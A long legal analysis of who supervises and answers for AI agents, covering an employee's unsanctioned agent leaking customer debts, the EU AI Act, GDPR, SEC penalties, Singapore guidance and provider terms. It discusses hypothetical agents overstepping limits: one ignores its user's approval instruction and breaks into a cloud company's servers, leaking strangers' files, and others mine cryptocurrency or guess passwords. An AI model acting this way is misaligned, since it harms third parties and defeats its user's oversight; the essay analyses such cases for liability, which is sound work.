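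The answer has few consequences while the agent only sends reminders about unpaid invoices, because the duty to assign trained overseers applies only to high-risk systems. It would matter more if the accountant asked the agent to rank applicants for a junior post in her team, which would be a high-risk use from December 2027. Under Article 25 of the Act, a person who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk also takes on the duties of a provider. A single Telegram message making that request could therefore be enough to give the accountant or her employer those duties.

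### Forbidden, tolerated, unknown or profitable

Two other bodies of law apply to the misdirected spreadsheet whoever the deployer is. One makes employers liable for wrongs that staff commit in the course of their employment. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, held in 1988 that an employer escapes this liability only if the employee acted outside her functions, without authorisation and for purposes unconnected with her job. The builder would still have to show that the accountant was at fault, presumably because she let an untested agent send financial data without checking it.

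The other is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company decides why it holds its customers' details and how it uses them, which makes it the "controller" of that data. It must keep the data secure, take steps to ensure that staff use it only on the company's instructions, and have a contract with any outside firm that processes it for the company. It has no such contract with the supplier of the accountant's model. An employee who took the data for her own purposes could become a controller, but the accountant was using it to collect the company's debts.

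If the company's rules forbid agents, it has decided not to deploy one and the accountant is acting outside its instructions and procedures, so she is probably the deployer. A ban that nobody enforces should count for less, since otherwise a company could avoid all of a deployer's duties with one sentence in the staff handbook. The ban gives the company little protection against the builder. The accountant had no authorisation, but chasing debts is her job and she did it for the company, so two of the three French conditions are not met. The ban does not defeat the GDPR claim either. In a 2024 case against juris, a German legal database company, the Court of Justice held that a controller cannot avoid paying compensation merely by blaming a person who acts under its authority. A company that forbids agents but lets any outside software connect to its mailboxes would struggle to argue that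 it had done enough.

In the tolerated version, the accountant's manager has seen the agent at work and said nothing. This may be the usual situation. According to MarketingProfs, 57 per cent in the Cybernews survey said their direct manager knew about and supported their use of unapproved tools. In the BlackFog survey, 21 per cent believed their employer would "turn a blind eye" as long as the work was done on time. Letting the agent carry on is a decision about how the company uses AI, so the company is the better candidate for deployer. It could reply that a line manager has no power to adopt software for it, which may be true in a large organisation with a formal approval process but is less persuasive in a company of 50 people. The company is in a worse position on liability than if it had banned the agent, because it can't easily say that the accountant lacked authorisation. It is also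 in a worse position under the GDPR, because someone in charge knew that customer data was leaving the company and did not stop it.

The unknown version, in which the company has no rule on agents and does not know that one is in use, is the hardest under the AI Act. The company could be treated as the deployer because it gave the accountant the task, left her to choose her tools and controls her work in general, and the Commission does not insist on technical control. However, a company can hardly assume responsibility for a decision it does not know about. The second argument fits the Commission's wording better, but it leads to an odd result. If the agent were ranking job applicants, the accountant would have to assign trained overseers, although she has no staff or training budget.

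Ignorance helps the company much less in the other two bodies of law. The French test does not depend on what the employer knew. Under the GDPR, a company must report a personal data breach to the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The 72 hours start late if nobody notices the breach, but the duty to keep the data secure applied from the beginning, and a company that cannot tell which software reads its mail may already have broken that duty.

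Suppose the company forbade agents, but by the end of the quarter this one has recovered €80,000 in late payments. If the directors bank the money without knowing how it came in, the ban still counts in their favour. Once they learn about the agent and let it continue because the results are good, they have made the decision that the Commission's definition requires, and this becomes tolerated use. Agency law might also bind the company to what the agent did before then, because a court could treat keeping the money as ratification. The AI Act has no equivalent rule, so the company probably does not become the deployer for that earlier period.

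Whether the employer profits also bears on liability. In *Rose v Plenty* (1976), a dairy had forbidden its milkmen to let children help on their rounds. One milkman let a 13-year-old boy help anyway and injured him by driving carelessly. The Court of Appeal held the employer liable, largely because the boy had been helping to deliver the employer's milk. The ban limited how the milkman was to do his job, and he was still doing that job. An English court would probably reason the same way about an accountant who used a forbidden tool to collect her employer's debts.

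### What banks paid for WhatsApp messages

American regulators have already penalised firms over technology that staff brought to work. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep the business messages they send and receive for at least three years. Staff at many large firms were discussing business by text and WhatsApp on their own phones, and the firms kept no copies. In December 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities admitted this and agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. The bank paid another $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms, and the CFTC announced more than $710 million against 11 financial institutions, with smaller rounds of penalties later.

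J.P. Morgan had forbidden the practice, but the SEC said that the firm had not enforced its policy and that some of the managing directors and supervisors responsible for enforcing it had broken it themselves. The SEC found that the firm had failed to keep records and to reasonably supervise its staff. It did not have to show that any message had harmed a customer.

Part of this reasoning applies directly to agents. The duty covered the firm's business messages on any device or app, and an unenforced ban did not satisfy it. If a broker's employee let an agent write to clients from a personal WhatsApp account, the firm would already be breaking the same rule. The GDPR's duty of security is similar, because it applies to the company's data wherever an employee takes it.

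But few employers have a record-keeping duty as broad as a broker's, and a building-supplies company isn't one of them. The penalties were also settlements, so no court tested the regulators' reasoning. Keeping records is also only part of oversight. A complete archive would have shown the company on Tuesday which spreadsheet went out on Monday, but by then the customer had already read it. The failure to supervise is a closer parallel, though the SEC was concerned with supervising people who wrote their own messages, while the accountant's agent sent reminders that the accountant had not read.

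The SEC also gave firms a reason to look for breaches. In September 2024 it imposed no penalty on Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that had reported its own failures, corrected them and cooperated. An employer worried about agents it doesn't know about has no comparable assurance from the authorities that enforce the GDPR or the AI Act.

### Bans and approved agents

In March 2026 the Chinese authorities told government agencies and state-owned enterprises to avoid installing OpenClaw on office devices. The Online Citizen's *Singapore warns against unrestricted use of OpenClaw AI agents on sensitive systems* attributes this to worries about data security, external communications and cyberattacks. A rule about office devices would not have covered the accountant, who used her own laptop. To keep her agent out, the company would have to control what can connect to its mailboxes.

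Bans also depend on people obeying them. In a 2026 survey by the IT supplier TrustedTech, nearly a third of employees said they would keep using AI tools even if workplace rules prohibited it and they risked discipline. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* (2026) also reports that 65 per cent of decision-makers used unapproved tools, against 31 per cent of the employees below them. Supervisors were among the worst offenders at J.P. Morgan too. The survey answers are self-reported, and some of the people who said they would defy a ban would probably comply after a first warning.

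Employees have much less reason to hide a personal agent if their employer provides an approved one that meets their needs. In the BlackFog survey, 63 per cent thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option. But *Lurking in the shadows*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports a survey in which 52 per cent said their employer provided approved tools and only 33 per cent said these fully met their needs.

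Singapore has published the most detailed advice on how to set up an approved agent. IMDA's case study, issued on 14 May 2026, recommends giving an agent its own identity and credentials instead of the employee's. It also recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one "all-powerful" agent, and advises against unrestricted access to files and applications. It repeats the general framework's advice on human approval for serious steps and on limits that the system itself enforces.

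For the accountant, this might mean giving the agent its own email address, letting it read only the invoice ledger, and having it hold each reminder until she approves it. The company could then tell her messages from the agent's in its logs, and could block the agent without locking her out. She would also have had a chance to see the attachment listing 40 customers' debts before the agent sent it to another customer.

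She could not have arranged most of this herself, since only the company can create a separate identity in its mail system. An employee who hides her agent therefore has to let it use her own identity. The advice may also rule out her choice of software. IMDA warns against using the open-source form of OpenClaw in systems that handle sensitive data. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency repeats this warning in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) and tells organisations to check whether newer variants, such as Nvidia's NemoClaw, meet their security requirements. A joint advisory of November 2026 tells people with personal agents to check with their employer before connecting work accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*.

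The Singapore government is also building an approved alternative for its own staff. The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) describes a register that will track who owns each agent and what it does, as part of a set of tools meant to give every government employee a secure digital assistant. A register identifies the overseer before anything goes wrong, but only for the agents that people enter in it.

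### Finding the agents without spying on the staff

An employer has to search for the remaining agents, and European law limits how it can do so. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had monitored an engineer's messaging account and read his private messages to his brother and his fiancée. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to respect for private life because the Romanian courts had not properly checked, among other things, whether he had received notice in advance, how far the monitoring went, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

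For agents, a company can often use a less intrusive method. It can list the outside applications with access to its mailboxes and require an administrator to approve new ones, without reading anyone's mail. That would probably have caught the accountant's agent on the Sunday if she connected it through a permission screen. It might miss an agent that worked through her own browser, because its clicks would look like hers. To detect such an agent, the company would have to record her screen or inspect her laptop, which also holds her family's correspondence. Limiting what her account can send, for instance by holding any attachment that lists many customers, would be more proportionate.

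Software that looks for agents by analysing how people behave may itself count as high-risk AI. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), writing about the Commission's guidance, notes that AI intended to monitor or evaluate performance in the workplace is high-risk, while routine tools with little effect on workers can fall outside the category. A list of connected applications should fall outside it. A system that scored each employee's honesty from her typing patterns might be high-risk, in which case the employer would need trained people to oversee it from December 2027.

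Monitoring can also push people away from the approved agent. Help Net Security suggests that some decision-makers may avoid approved platforms because they do not want their AI use recorded under their names. Giving the agent a separate identity helps, because the company can log everything the agent does without logging all of the accountant's own work. The company should also promise in writing not to use those logs to judge how hard she works, or she will have a good reason to go back to her own laptop.

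## A consumer with a personal assistant

The Lyon accountant's employer could have trained her, given her an approved agent and checked which software was reading its mail. Someone who uses an agent at home has nobody to do this for them. In the IMDA group's hypothetical case, Alice told her assistant to ask before any sensitive step and went to sleep. At midnight, the assistant broke into cloud company Z's servers to get her card details and book a class, and strangers' files became public.

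She had been fairly careful. The card had a spending limit, she had shared the document through a secure link, and she had given the agent examples of when to ask her, such as before any purchase. The terms of Company Y, which supplied the assistant, allowed everyday errands like restaurant bookings and prohibited illegal uses.

### Why the group kept her as a user

The group briefly considered treating Alice as a deployer too, because she had set the agent's goals and constraints, but generally felt that she should remain a user. In the group's scheme, a deployer uses agents for an enterprise's purposes, and a footnote cites the AI Act's definition in support.

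The argument for calling Alice a deployer had some merit. Like the accountant, she had decided to use the agent and what to use it for, which is roughly what the European Commission means by authority over a system. But Alice wanted a class for herself, while the accountant was collecting debts for her employer.

Whether Alice counts as a deployer matters little in a negligence claim, because a court would ask what she could have done and whether she did it. It matters much more under the AI Act and under any rule that makes deployers liable for harm regardless of fault.

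### What each party controlled

The group drew up a table of what each party controlled and what reasonable care might have required of it. In shortened form:

| Party | What it controlled | What reasonable care might have required |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, data, safety tests, built-in limits | Training the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal or harmful acts; disclosing where it remains unreliable |
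| Toolmaker | The component that clicks and types in the browser | Possibly extra safeguards, such as blocking websites known to be harmful |
| Company Y | The agent's design, standing instructions, tools and approval steps | Testing for disobedience and illegal acts; building in oversight features; disclosing the remaining risks |
| Alice | Her instructions, monitoring and approvals | Adding limits of her own, as she did; watching the agent, to an extent the group left open |
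| Z | Very little over the agent | Industry-standard security; perhaps defences against agents in particular |
| People whose data leaked | Where they stored their files | Nothing |

The toolmaker has a good defence, because its component correctly carried out the clicks that the model chose. Z is in a weaker position than an ordinary bystander, because agents were already using its systems to fetch documents. The group asked whether such a company should guard against agents specifically, for instance with the puzzles websites use to keep software out. It thought the answer might depend on whether the company knew about or wanted the agents' visits, and might change as agents become common.

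Y builds the oversight features and Alice uses them, much as the AI Act divides oversight between a provider and an employer. But unlike the logistics company, which could put a recruiter on the night shift, Alice has no one to share the oversight with.

Her limit was also weaker than it looked because it was only a sentence in a prompt, which the agent interpreted correctly but did not follow. Y could have provided an approval step in which the software blocked any purchase or new login until she tapped a button. The group did not specify whether Y offered one. If Y didn't, that is probably the best argument that it was at fault.

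### What a non-technical user owes to strangers

Negligence law compares a defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person in the same position. For a general-purpose agent sold to the public, the group proposed a "reasonable non-technical user" standard. It thought dividing users into more skill levels could be unwieldy. Courts could still adjust the standard to the person, as they do when they expect more of a company's executive directors than of its non-executive ones. A software engineer who used the same assistant might have to take more care than Alice.

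The group was unsure how much such a user must monitor the agent. Y's agent could do many kinds of things by default, and any of them might go wrong at any point, so a user with a duty to catch every unsafe act would have to watch constantly. If the agent ran ten errands a day at 20 minutes each, Alice would spend more than three hours watching it. She also might not understand what she saw. A non-technical user who had stayed up until midnight would have seen text and screens going past, and could easily have mistaken the break-in for an ordinary login.

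A more realistic standard would cover what she could do beforehand and what she did once she knew of a problem. She could limit the agent's access and spending, read a clear warning, and think before approving a request. She would be much easier to blame if the agent had forced its way into another account the week before and she had kept using it unchanged, or if an alert had woken her and she had understood it but gone back to sleep.

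### Who pays if someone must be at fault

Z and the people whose data leaked would first have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. Singapore's courts ask whether the damage was foreseeable, whether the parties' relationship was close enough, and whether policy reasons weigh against a duty. The group generally agreed that each party could foresee that its carelessness might harm Z and the others, but had more trouble deciding whether the relationship was close enough. Y may have been best placed to prevent the break-in, but a duty to everyone whose computers the agent might reach would be a duty to the whole world. One reply was that companies intend such products for use at scale and are already expected to fix security flaws in them. Some members also argued that having more control itself makes a company's relationship with the people it may harm closer.

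If there was a duty, the table helps a court decide who breached it. The claimants must then prove that the breach caused their losses. The agent's written reasoning helps Alice here because it indicates that the agent knew her instruction and gave it less weight than the class, so a better prompt would probably have made no difference. But the written reasoning may not accurately explain why the agent acted. To establish more, the claimants would need training data, logs and proprietary code. In The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the chief technology officer of GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, doubts that an ordinary consumer would ever get access to these.

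The defendant must also have been reasonably able to foresee the type of loss, but need not have foreseen how it would happen. The group's example is a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company running it may not have expected theft, but it did expect that the agent could lose people money, and that may be enough. Alice's case depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. The court could call it "financial loss to others", which is a foreseeable result of giving software a browser and a credit card, or "identity theft after a cyberattack", which is a much less obvious result of booking a class.

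The GovTech officer overstates the case in writing that "Nobody could have predicted" the break-in, since the IMDA paper itself cites a real agent that began diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Some members went to the other extreme and argued that, because everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, anyone who builds or uses one might be taken to have foreseen and accepted the risk. The group noted that foreseeability remains a problem unless someone defines the type of harm. Without that definition, a company that merely knew its product was unpredictable would be treated as having foreseen everything the product did.

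On these facts, Alice would probably owe nothing. Y is the defendant most likely to lose, but it could still win on closeness or on the type of harm. If Z's security had been poor, Z might have received less compensation and might have owed money to the people whose files it stored. But Z took standard precautions, so quite possibly everyone took reasonable care and the victims of identity theft would bear their own losses.

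### Making someone pay without fault

Strict liability would avoid much of this, because the claimants would not have to prove that anyone was careless. An English example is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine and the reservoir's owner had to pay. Some of the group thought an agent's unexpected behaviour resembled the escaping water, but others were wary of classing agents with the "dangerous things" the rule covers.

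The group considered a scheme in which a defined set of companies shares liability from the start. Victims could claim against any of them, and the companies would then divide the compensation, partly according to what each controlled. Disputes over each company's share would depend on complex technical evidence and could take a long time. One company might therefore pay first, because it had the most money or was closest to the incident, and then recover the others' shares from them. Choosing the set of companies, or the one that pays first, would be difficult.

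The group's examples of companies for this set are the model developer, the system provider and the deployer. Keeping Alice as a user could save her a great deal of money, because as a deployer she might owe strangers compensation for a cyberattack that happened while she slept, even if she had done everything anyone could expect of her.

Supporters of strict liability in the group wanted to spare users and victims the technical disputes, and expected it to push companies towards narrower products and better safeguards. Opponents objected that companies would face open-ended bills, because harm from an agent can spread in ways that harm from a defective kettle does not. They also raised moral hazard, meaning that users might take less care if companies had to pay for the harm, and objected that a company that tested its agent thoroughly would be treated the same as one that did not. Supporters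 replied that even a responsible company chose to sell something it knew to be unpredictable.

The objection about testing seems overstated. A company that tests well should cause fewer accidents and so pay less often, even if each accident costs it as much as it would a careless rival. The worry about open-ended bills is more serious, and the group discussed ways to limit them. Strict liability might apply only to high-risk uses, or only where a business sells to consumers. It might be capped, or stop at one or two "hops" from the agent. On a natural reading, Z is one hop away and the people whose data leaked are two, so a one-hop rule would compensate the cloud company but not the victims of identity theft. A court could also presume fault until the company disproved it, which would help when evidence is missing while keeping negligence as the test.

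Singapore's existing strict liability for products covers only narrow cases and does not extend to losses from AI. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will cover AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells's summary of the paper. The directive would not help much here, because only individuals can claim under it, which excludes Z, and neither a purely financial loss nor a breach of privacy is enough by itself.

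### What the AI Act leaves out

Two provisions of the AI Act free Alice from a deployer's duties. Article 3(4) excludes personal non-professional use from the definition of a deployer. Under Article 2(10), in the wording given by the German data protection firm DATUREX, the Act "does not apply to obligations of deployers who are natural persons" using AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity". The overlap is awkward because a person excluded by the definition has no deployer's obligations for Article 2(10) to remove. Only Article 2(10) includes the word "purely". Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which appears to reproduce the Act as amended in 2026, still contains Article 2(10).

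The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat the two provisions together and require the activity to be both personal and non-professional. A householder who uses facial recognition to watch his own front door is exempt, even if he has to give some of the footage to the police. The exemption does not cover criminal activity, which the Commission does not accept as purely personal, whether or not it makes money. A user who breaches consumer or data protection law keeps the exemption, but that law continues to apply.

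A person who did what Alice's agent did to Z would probably have committed a crime. Alice should still qualify for the exemption, since she was booking a class and neither asked for nor knew about the break-in. If she had told the agent to get the card details by any means, including hacking, she could hardly call the activity purely personal.

Private users have none of the duties that the Act gives to deployers. For a high-risk system, these include the Article 26 duties that the logistics company has, such as assigning trained overseers. Private users also don't have to tell people that AI is being used to recognise their emotions or sort them by biometric data, and they don't have to label deepfakes. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* places someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media outside the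 Act.

The provider keeps its duties. The European Commission gives the example of emotion recognition software intended purely for private use, perhaps by an autistic person who wants help reading faces. The user has no duties as a deployer, but the software is still a high-risk system, and its provider must comply fully with the Act. That includes designing the software so that people can oversee it, even though the law doesn't require anyone to do so.

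Y's assistant isn't high-risk, so Y has fewer duties. Since 2 August 2026, Y has had to design the agent so that people who deal with it directly know that it is an AI system, unless this is obvious. If the agent chatted with the receptionist at the class, the design would have to make this clear to her. The rule does not cover communication between machines, so it did not apply when the agent entered Z's servers. Y must also mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect that they are AI-generated, though systems on the market before 2 August have until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

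If Alice had used a free, open-source agent such as OpenClaw, she and its publisher might each have benefited from a different exemption. The Act does not apply to systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules. For an ordinary errand, little would remain beyond the duty to disclose that the agent is AI.

Even without the exemption, Alice's case would have had the same gap in oversight. If she had been a deployer, the Act still would not have required her to oversee the agent, because booking a class is not a high-risk use. Nor did the Act require Y to design the agent for human oversight.

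### The household exemption in data protection law

The GDPR has its own exemption, in Article 2(2)(c), for an individual's "purely personal or household activity". The EU's Court of Justice narrowly interpreted the same words in an older directive.

Bodil Lindqvist helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish. At the end of 1998 she set up web pages at home with information for parishioners. The pages described 18 colleagues in a mildly humorous style, giving their jobs, hobbies and some telephone numbers, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working part-time. A Swedish court fined her 4,000 kronor (about €450). The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003) held that publishing the pages was not a purely personal or domestic activity, because she had made the data "accessible to an indefinite number of people" (quoted by Out-Law News).

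František Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves of his house after strangers had attacked his family for several years and repeatedly broken their windows. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. According to the judgment reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-212/13, Ryneš*, the camera could not turn, new footage overwrote the old, and only Ryneš had access to it. He had published none of it. One night in October 2007, somebody broke a window with a catapult. The police used the recording to identify two suspects, and one of them challenged the legality of the camera. The Czech data protection authority fined Ryneš.

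The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-212/13* (2014) held that the exemption did not protect Ryneš, because his camera covered a public space and so pointed outwards from his private setting. The Court emphasised the word "purely" and held that exceptions to data protection must go no further than strictly necessary. Ryneš's reasons did not bring him within the exemption, but the national court could still take account of his legitimate interest in protecting his family. He also did not have to inform passers-by if that would take disproportionate effort.

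The German lawyer Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 11 December 2014, C-212/13, Ryneš* applies the decision to the GDPR, and his note on *Lindqvist* does the same for that earlier decision. Applying the two decisions to agents is less straightforward. An agent that books a class sends its owner's details to one business. If it also invites two friends, it uses their addresses for private correspondence, which the old directive gave as an example of exempt activity. An agent reaches outwards in a sense when it visits other companies' websites, but so does anyone who sends an email. *Ryneš* concerned continuous recording of whoever walked past, and applying it to every online errand would be a stretch.

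The break-in is harder to classify. The leaked files became available to an indefinite number of people, as Lindqvist's pages did. But Lindqvist chose to publish, while Alice made no decision about the strangers' data, so it would be odd to call Alice its controller. Z had a duty to keep the files secure in any case. Under the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for private processing, so Y cannot rely on Alice's exemption when it handles personal data.

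The same act can also fall under one exemption but not the other. If Alice makes a deepfake of a neighbour and posts it on a public page, the Commission would regard this as personal use under the AI Act. Under *Lindqvist*, however, it would not be a household activity, so the neighbour could rely on the GDPR.

### A class, a shop and a nanny

When Alice books a class, both exemptions apply. Suppose she also runs a small online lamp shop and uses the same assistant to answer customers and reorder stock. Under the European Commission's test, running a business is professional activity, like collecting an employer's debts, so Alice is a deployer for the shop, even in a month when it loses money. She probably would not be a deployer if she just sold one old lamp second-hand. The Commission does not set a sales or income threshold.

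Becoming a deployer adds few duties for her. Answering customers isn't a high-risk use, so she doesn't have to appoint a trained overseer. She must take measures on AI literacy and label any deepfake she posts, such as a realistic video of an invented customer praising her lamps. She also becomes the controller of her customers' names and addresses, because the household exemption does not cover a business.

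The exemption depends on the activity, so Alice can change roles between two messages to the same agent. If the agent had broken into Z's servers to get photographs of her lamps, she would have been a deployer. Z's outage and the leak would have been the same, and she would have been no more able to see or stop the break-in.

In the third variation, 40 people answer Alice's advertisement for a nanny, and she asks the agent to pick five to interview. From December 2027, a company that did this would need a trained overseer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover such uses. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the test is whether the system materially influences the hiring decision, so making the final choice herself would not take Alice's use out of the high-risk category.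 Hogan Lovells reports that employment includes work by freelancers and service providers, so hiring a self-employed nanny counts too.

But these guidelines are about the use, and Alice may still be exempt as a private person. She earns nothing from hiring a nanny and is doing it for her family. However, she is about to become an employer, and her decision affects 40 people's work. A court that read "purely" as strictly as the Court of Justice did in *Ryneš* might hold that choosing among strangers for a paid job is not purely personal. But *Ryneš* rested on the right to privacy and need not govern the AI Act. The Commission's examples of private use do not include hiring, but its test is whether the individual is earning money or pursuing an occupation, which points towards exempting Alice.

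If she is exempt, the 35 rejected applicants have no right under the Act to know that she used AI, and nobody has to check the agent's choices. A nanny agency using the same agent on the same CVs would have had to tell the applicants about the AI and have someone check its choices. Y would have a provider's duties if it marketed the assistant for screening job applicants, even if it sold only to households. If Y's terms cover only everyday errands, it has a good argument that the assistant is not a high-risk system.

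Article 25, which could make the accountant a provider for changing a system's intended purpose, could also apply to Alice. It covers any "other third-party" as well as deployers, but Article 2(10) exempts private individuals only from the duties of deployers. Read literally, these articles could exempt Alice from a deployer's lighter duties while her request makes her subject to a provider's heavier ones, including technical documentation. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted that. A court could avoid it by holding that the intended purpose is whatever Y specified, and that a private customer who ignores it has misused the assistant without changing its purpose.

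It is also unclear whether data protection law's household exemption covers Alice. Reading 40 applications at home looks like a household activity, but hiring someone is connected with that person's profession. If Alice posted the agent's ranking in a parents' forum that anyone could read, the exemption would not apply under *Lindqvist*.

### Whether to keep the exemption

The best reason to keep the exemption is that enforcing a deployer's duties at home would intrude on private life. To check whether Alice supervised her agent, an authority would have to read her instructions to it, and people ask their assistants about illnesses, debts and divorces. She would also have to give the authority the agent's logs, which would contain much of the same information.

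The duties don't suit a household either. Like the accountant, Alice has no staff to appoint as overseers. Nobody has trained her, and she cannot redesign the agent. Giving her an oversight duty she could not perform would protect nobody, though it might let Y blame her. The duties would also be out of proportion to the risk of most errands.

One counterargument is that harm to a third party does not depend on the user's motive. If a thief empties someone's bank account, that person loses the same amount whether the agent was booking a class or ordering stock. *Ryneš* is the best precedent for this argument. Mr Ryneš had a very sympathetic motive, but the Court based its decision on where his camera pointed.

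This argument is right about the harm, but the remedy it proposes is weaker. Making Alice a deployer would have given the people whose data leaked neither of the things they needed, which were a safer agent, which Y could have provided, and someone to compensate them. The exemption doesn't protect her from a negligence claim, so a careless user may still have to pay damages.

The exemption removes protection that the nanny applicants would otherwise have had. It would be reasonable to narrow it for private decisions about other people's work, as long as a household could perform the resulting duties. Alice could tell the applicants that she used an agent, and read the 35 applications it rejected before she turned anyone down. Reading them would take her two hours and twenty minutes, at four minutes each.

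## Terms of service that make the user responsible

The AI Act does not require someone who uses an agent at home to supervise it, but her contract with the provider may. Section 14 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026, version of 13 November) covers "dots and related agentic features". Dots are OpenAI's name for autonomous agents. The section makes the user responsible for the "actions they take and content they share on your behalf". It also requires her to provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes giving the agent clear instructions and limits and reviewing its actions and messages. If the agent can buy things, she must give it guidance on purchases, monitor her accounts, and promptly report any errors to her bank or payment provider.

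The supervision duty is recent. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, lists section 14 as an addition in *OpenAI Service Terms* and dates the change to 30 September 2026. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), consumers were already responsible for everything that happened under their accounts. A consumer who does not agree to a change in the terms must stop using the services.

### What the contracts contain

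OpenAI's Terms of Use, which took effect on 1 January 2026, cover individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Residents of those places accept separate terms. Businesses accept a Services Agreement, and the Service terms apply alongside both contracts.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025 and incorporate its Acceptable Use Policy. An archived copy of the consumer terms makes users responsible for "all Inputs you submit to our Services and all Actions". According to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), the latest version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026 and applies to anyone who uses Anthropic's models, including people using Claude through another company's product.

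| | OpenAI, consumers | OpenAI, businesses | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must supervise | The user | The customer | The user answers for "all Actions"; a person must oversee high-impact decisions |
| Who must approve actions | The user reviews actions, but the agent need not wait for her | The same, and the customer also judges whether outputs are accurate | In high-risk health, legal and financial uses, a person who can change Claude's recommendations |
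| What is forbidden | Illegal or harmful use; bypassing safety measures; using output about people to decide on jobs, credit or housing | Using the models outside their documentation, or letting end users do so | Uses such as election interference and weapons development; sustained cruelty to the models |
| What the company may monitor or suspend | It may use content to enforce its terms, and suspend accounts whose use could harm anyone | It may remove shared custom versions of ChatGPT at any time | It may suspend business access over a security or compliance issue |
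| Who bears loss | The user; OpenAI pays at most 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | The customer, except for some intellectual property claims | The user answers for actions; businesses bear the cost of a suspension |

Section 14 does not require an OpenAI agent to wait for approval before it acts. A user who reads a list of the day's purchases in the evening has reviewed the agent's actions, but too late to prevent them.

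Anthropic is stricter about some uses. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that high-risk health, legal and financial uses now require a person with the authority to review and change what Claude recommends. It also mentions a hardware standard for agents that requires a qualified person to observe autonomous actions and stop them if necessary. These rules resemble Article 14 of the AI Act, but a private company wrote them and can change them.

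OpenAI bans consumers from using output about a person to make decisions that could materially affect them. A parent who let ChatGPT choose which nannies to interview would probably break this rule even if she checked every choice.

Under OpenAI's terms, consumers use its output at their "sole risk", and someone who paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240. The terms also prohibit class actions. Most disputes must go to arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening an account, though users can still go to a small claims court.

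OpenAI will cover its business customers against claims that output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless, for example, the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. The Service terms contain no similar promise for losses caused by an agent that deletes files or orders the wrong goods.

The MIT licence, one of the most common licences for open-source software, is much shorter. It lets anyone use and change the software, supplies it "as is", and excludes the authors' liability. It does not mention supervision, and users have no account that the authors could suspend.

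Someone who connects a self-hosted agent to a commercial model must also accept the model company's terms, which may be written for businesses. OpenAI's business terms govern its API, the connection through which other software calls its models. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* describes the same arrangement at Anthropic. If the woman planning her weekend in Lisbon ran OpenClaw through one of these APIs, she would be a private user under the AI Act but have a business customer's contract.

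### The "solely responsible" clause

*It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one of the biggest builders of agents has updated its Commercial Terms, under which a business customer is "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake.

The contracts confirm only part of this. In a 2025 copy of its Services Agreement, OpenAI makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate and suitable. OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms*, which the Services Agreement replaced, contained almost the same sentence but added "including by utilizing human review as appropriate"; the corresponding sentence in the 2025 copy doesn't mention human review. The agreement online in May 2026 was dated 1 December 2025, and the only change that ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that month was to its header.

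Anthropic is a closer match for the name, because it calls its business contract the Commercial Terms of Service. But on 21 October 2026 those terms were still dated 17 June 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change since it began tracking them. The report of a new clause is unconfirmed. Anthropic may have updated the terms in the three weeks before the law firm's article, or the firm may have meant another company.

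Responsibility for using an output is also narrower than responsibility for every mistake the AI makes. A company that emails a customer an inaccurate draft has used an output. If an agent acting on its own deletes the company's database, it is less clear that the company has "used" anything. Section 14 of the Service terms covers this case by making the customer responsible for the agent's actions as well.

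### How the duty passes down the chain

Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on OpenAI's model and offers it to the woman going to Lisbon. OpenAI requires the company to follow the API's documentation and to ensure its end users do too. The older Business Terms also made the company responsible for everything its end users did through its application.

If the travel company built on Claude, Anthropic's usage policy would also apply to the woman, although she might never have visited Anthropic's website. Marks & Clerk warn that a business may be exposed to the behaviour of its users, and advise it to consider whether its terms cover conduct that would break Anthropic's policy. The company therefore writes its own terms, which make the woman responsible for her bookings.

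The travel company takes on its duties without most of what OpenAI knows about the model, such as how often it ignored instructions in tests. The woman can't choose which tools the agent has or when it must ask for approval. She knows what she wants, so she is the right person to notice that the dates are wrong, but not to notice that the agent has started guessing passwords.

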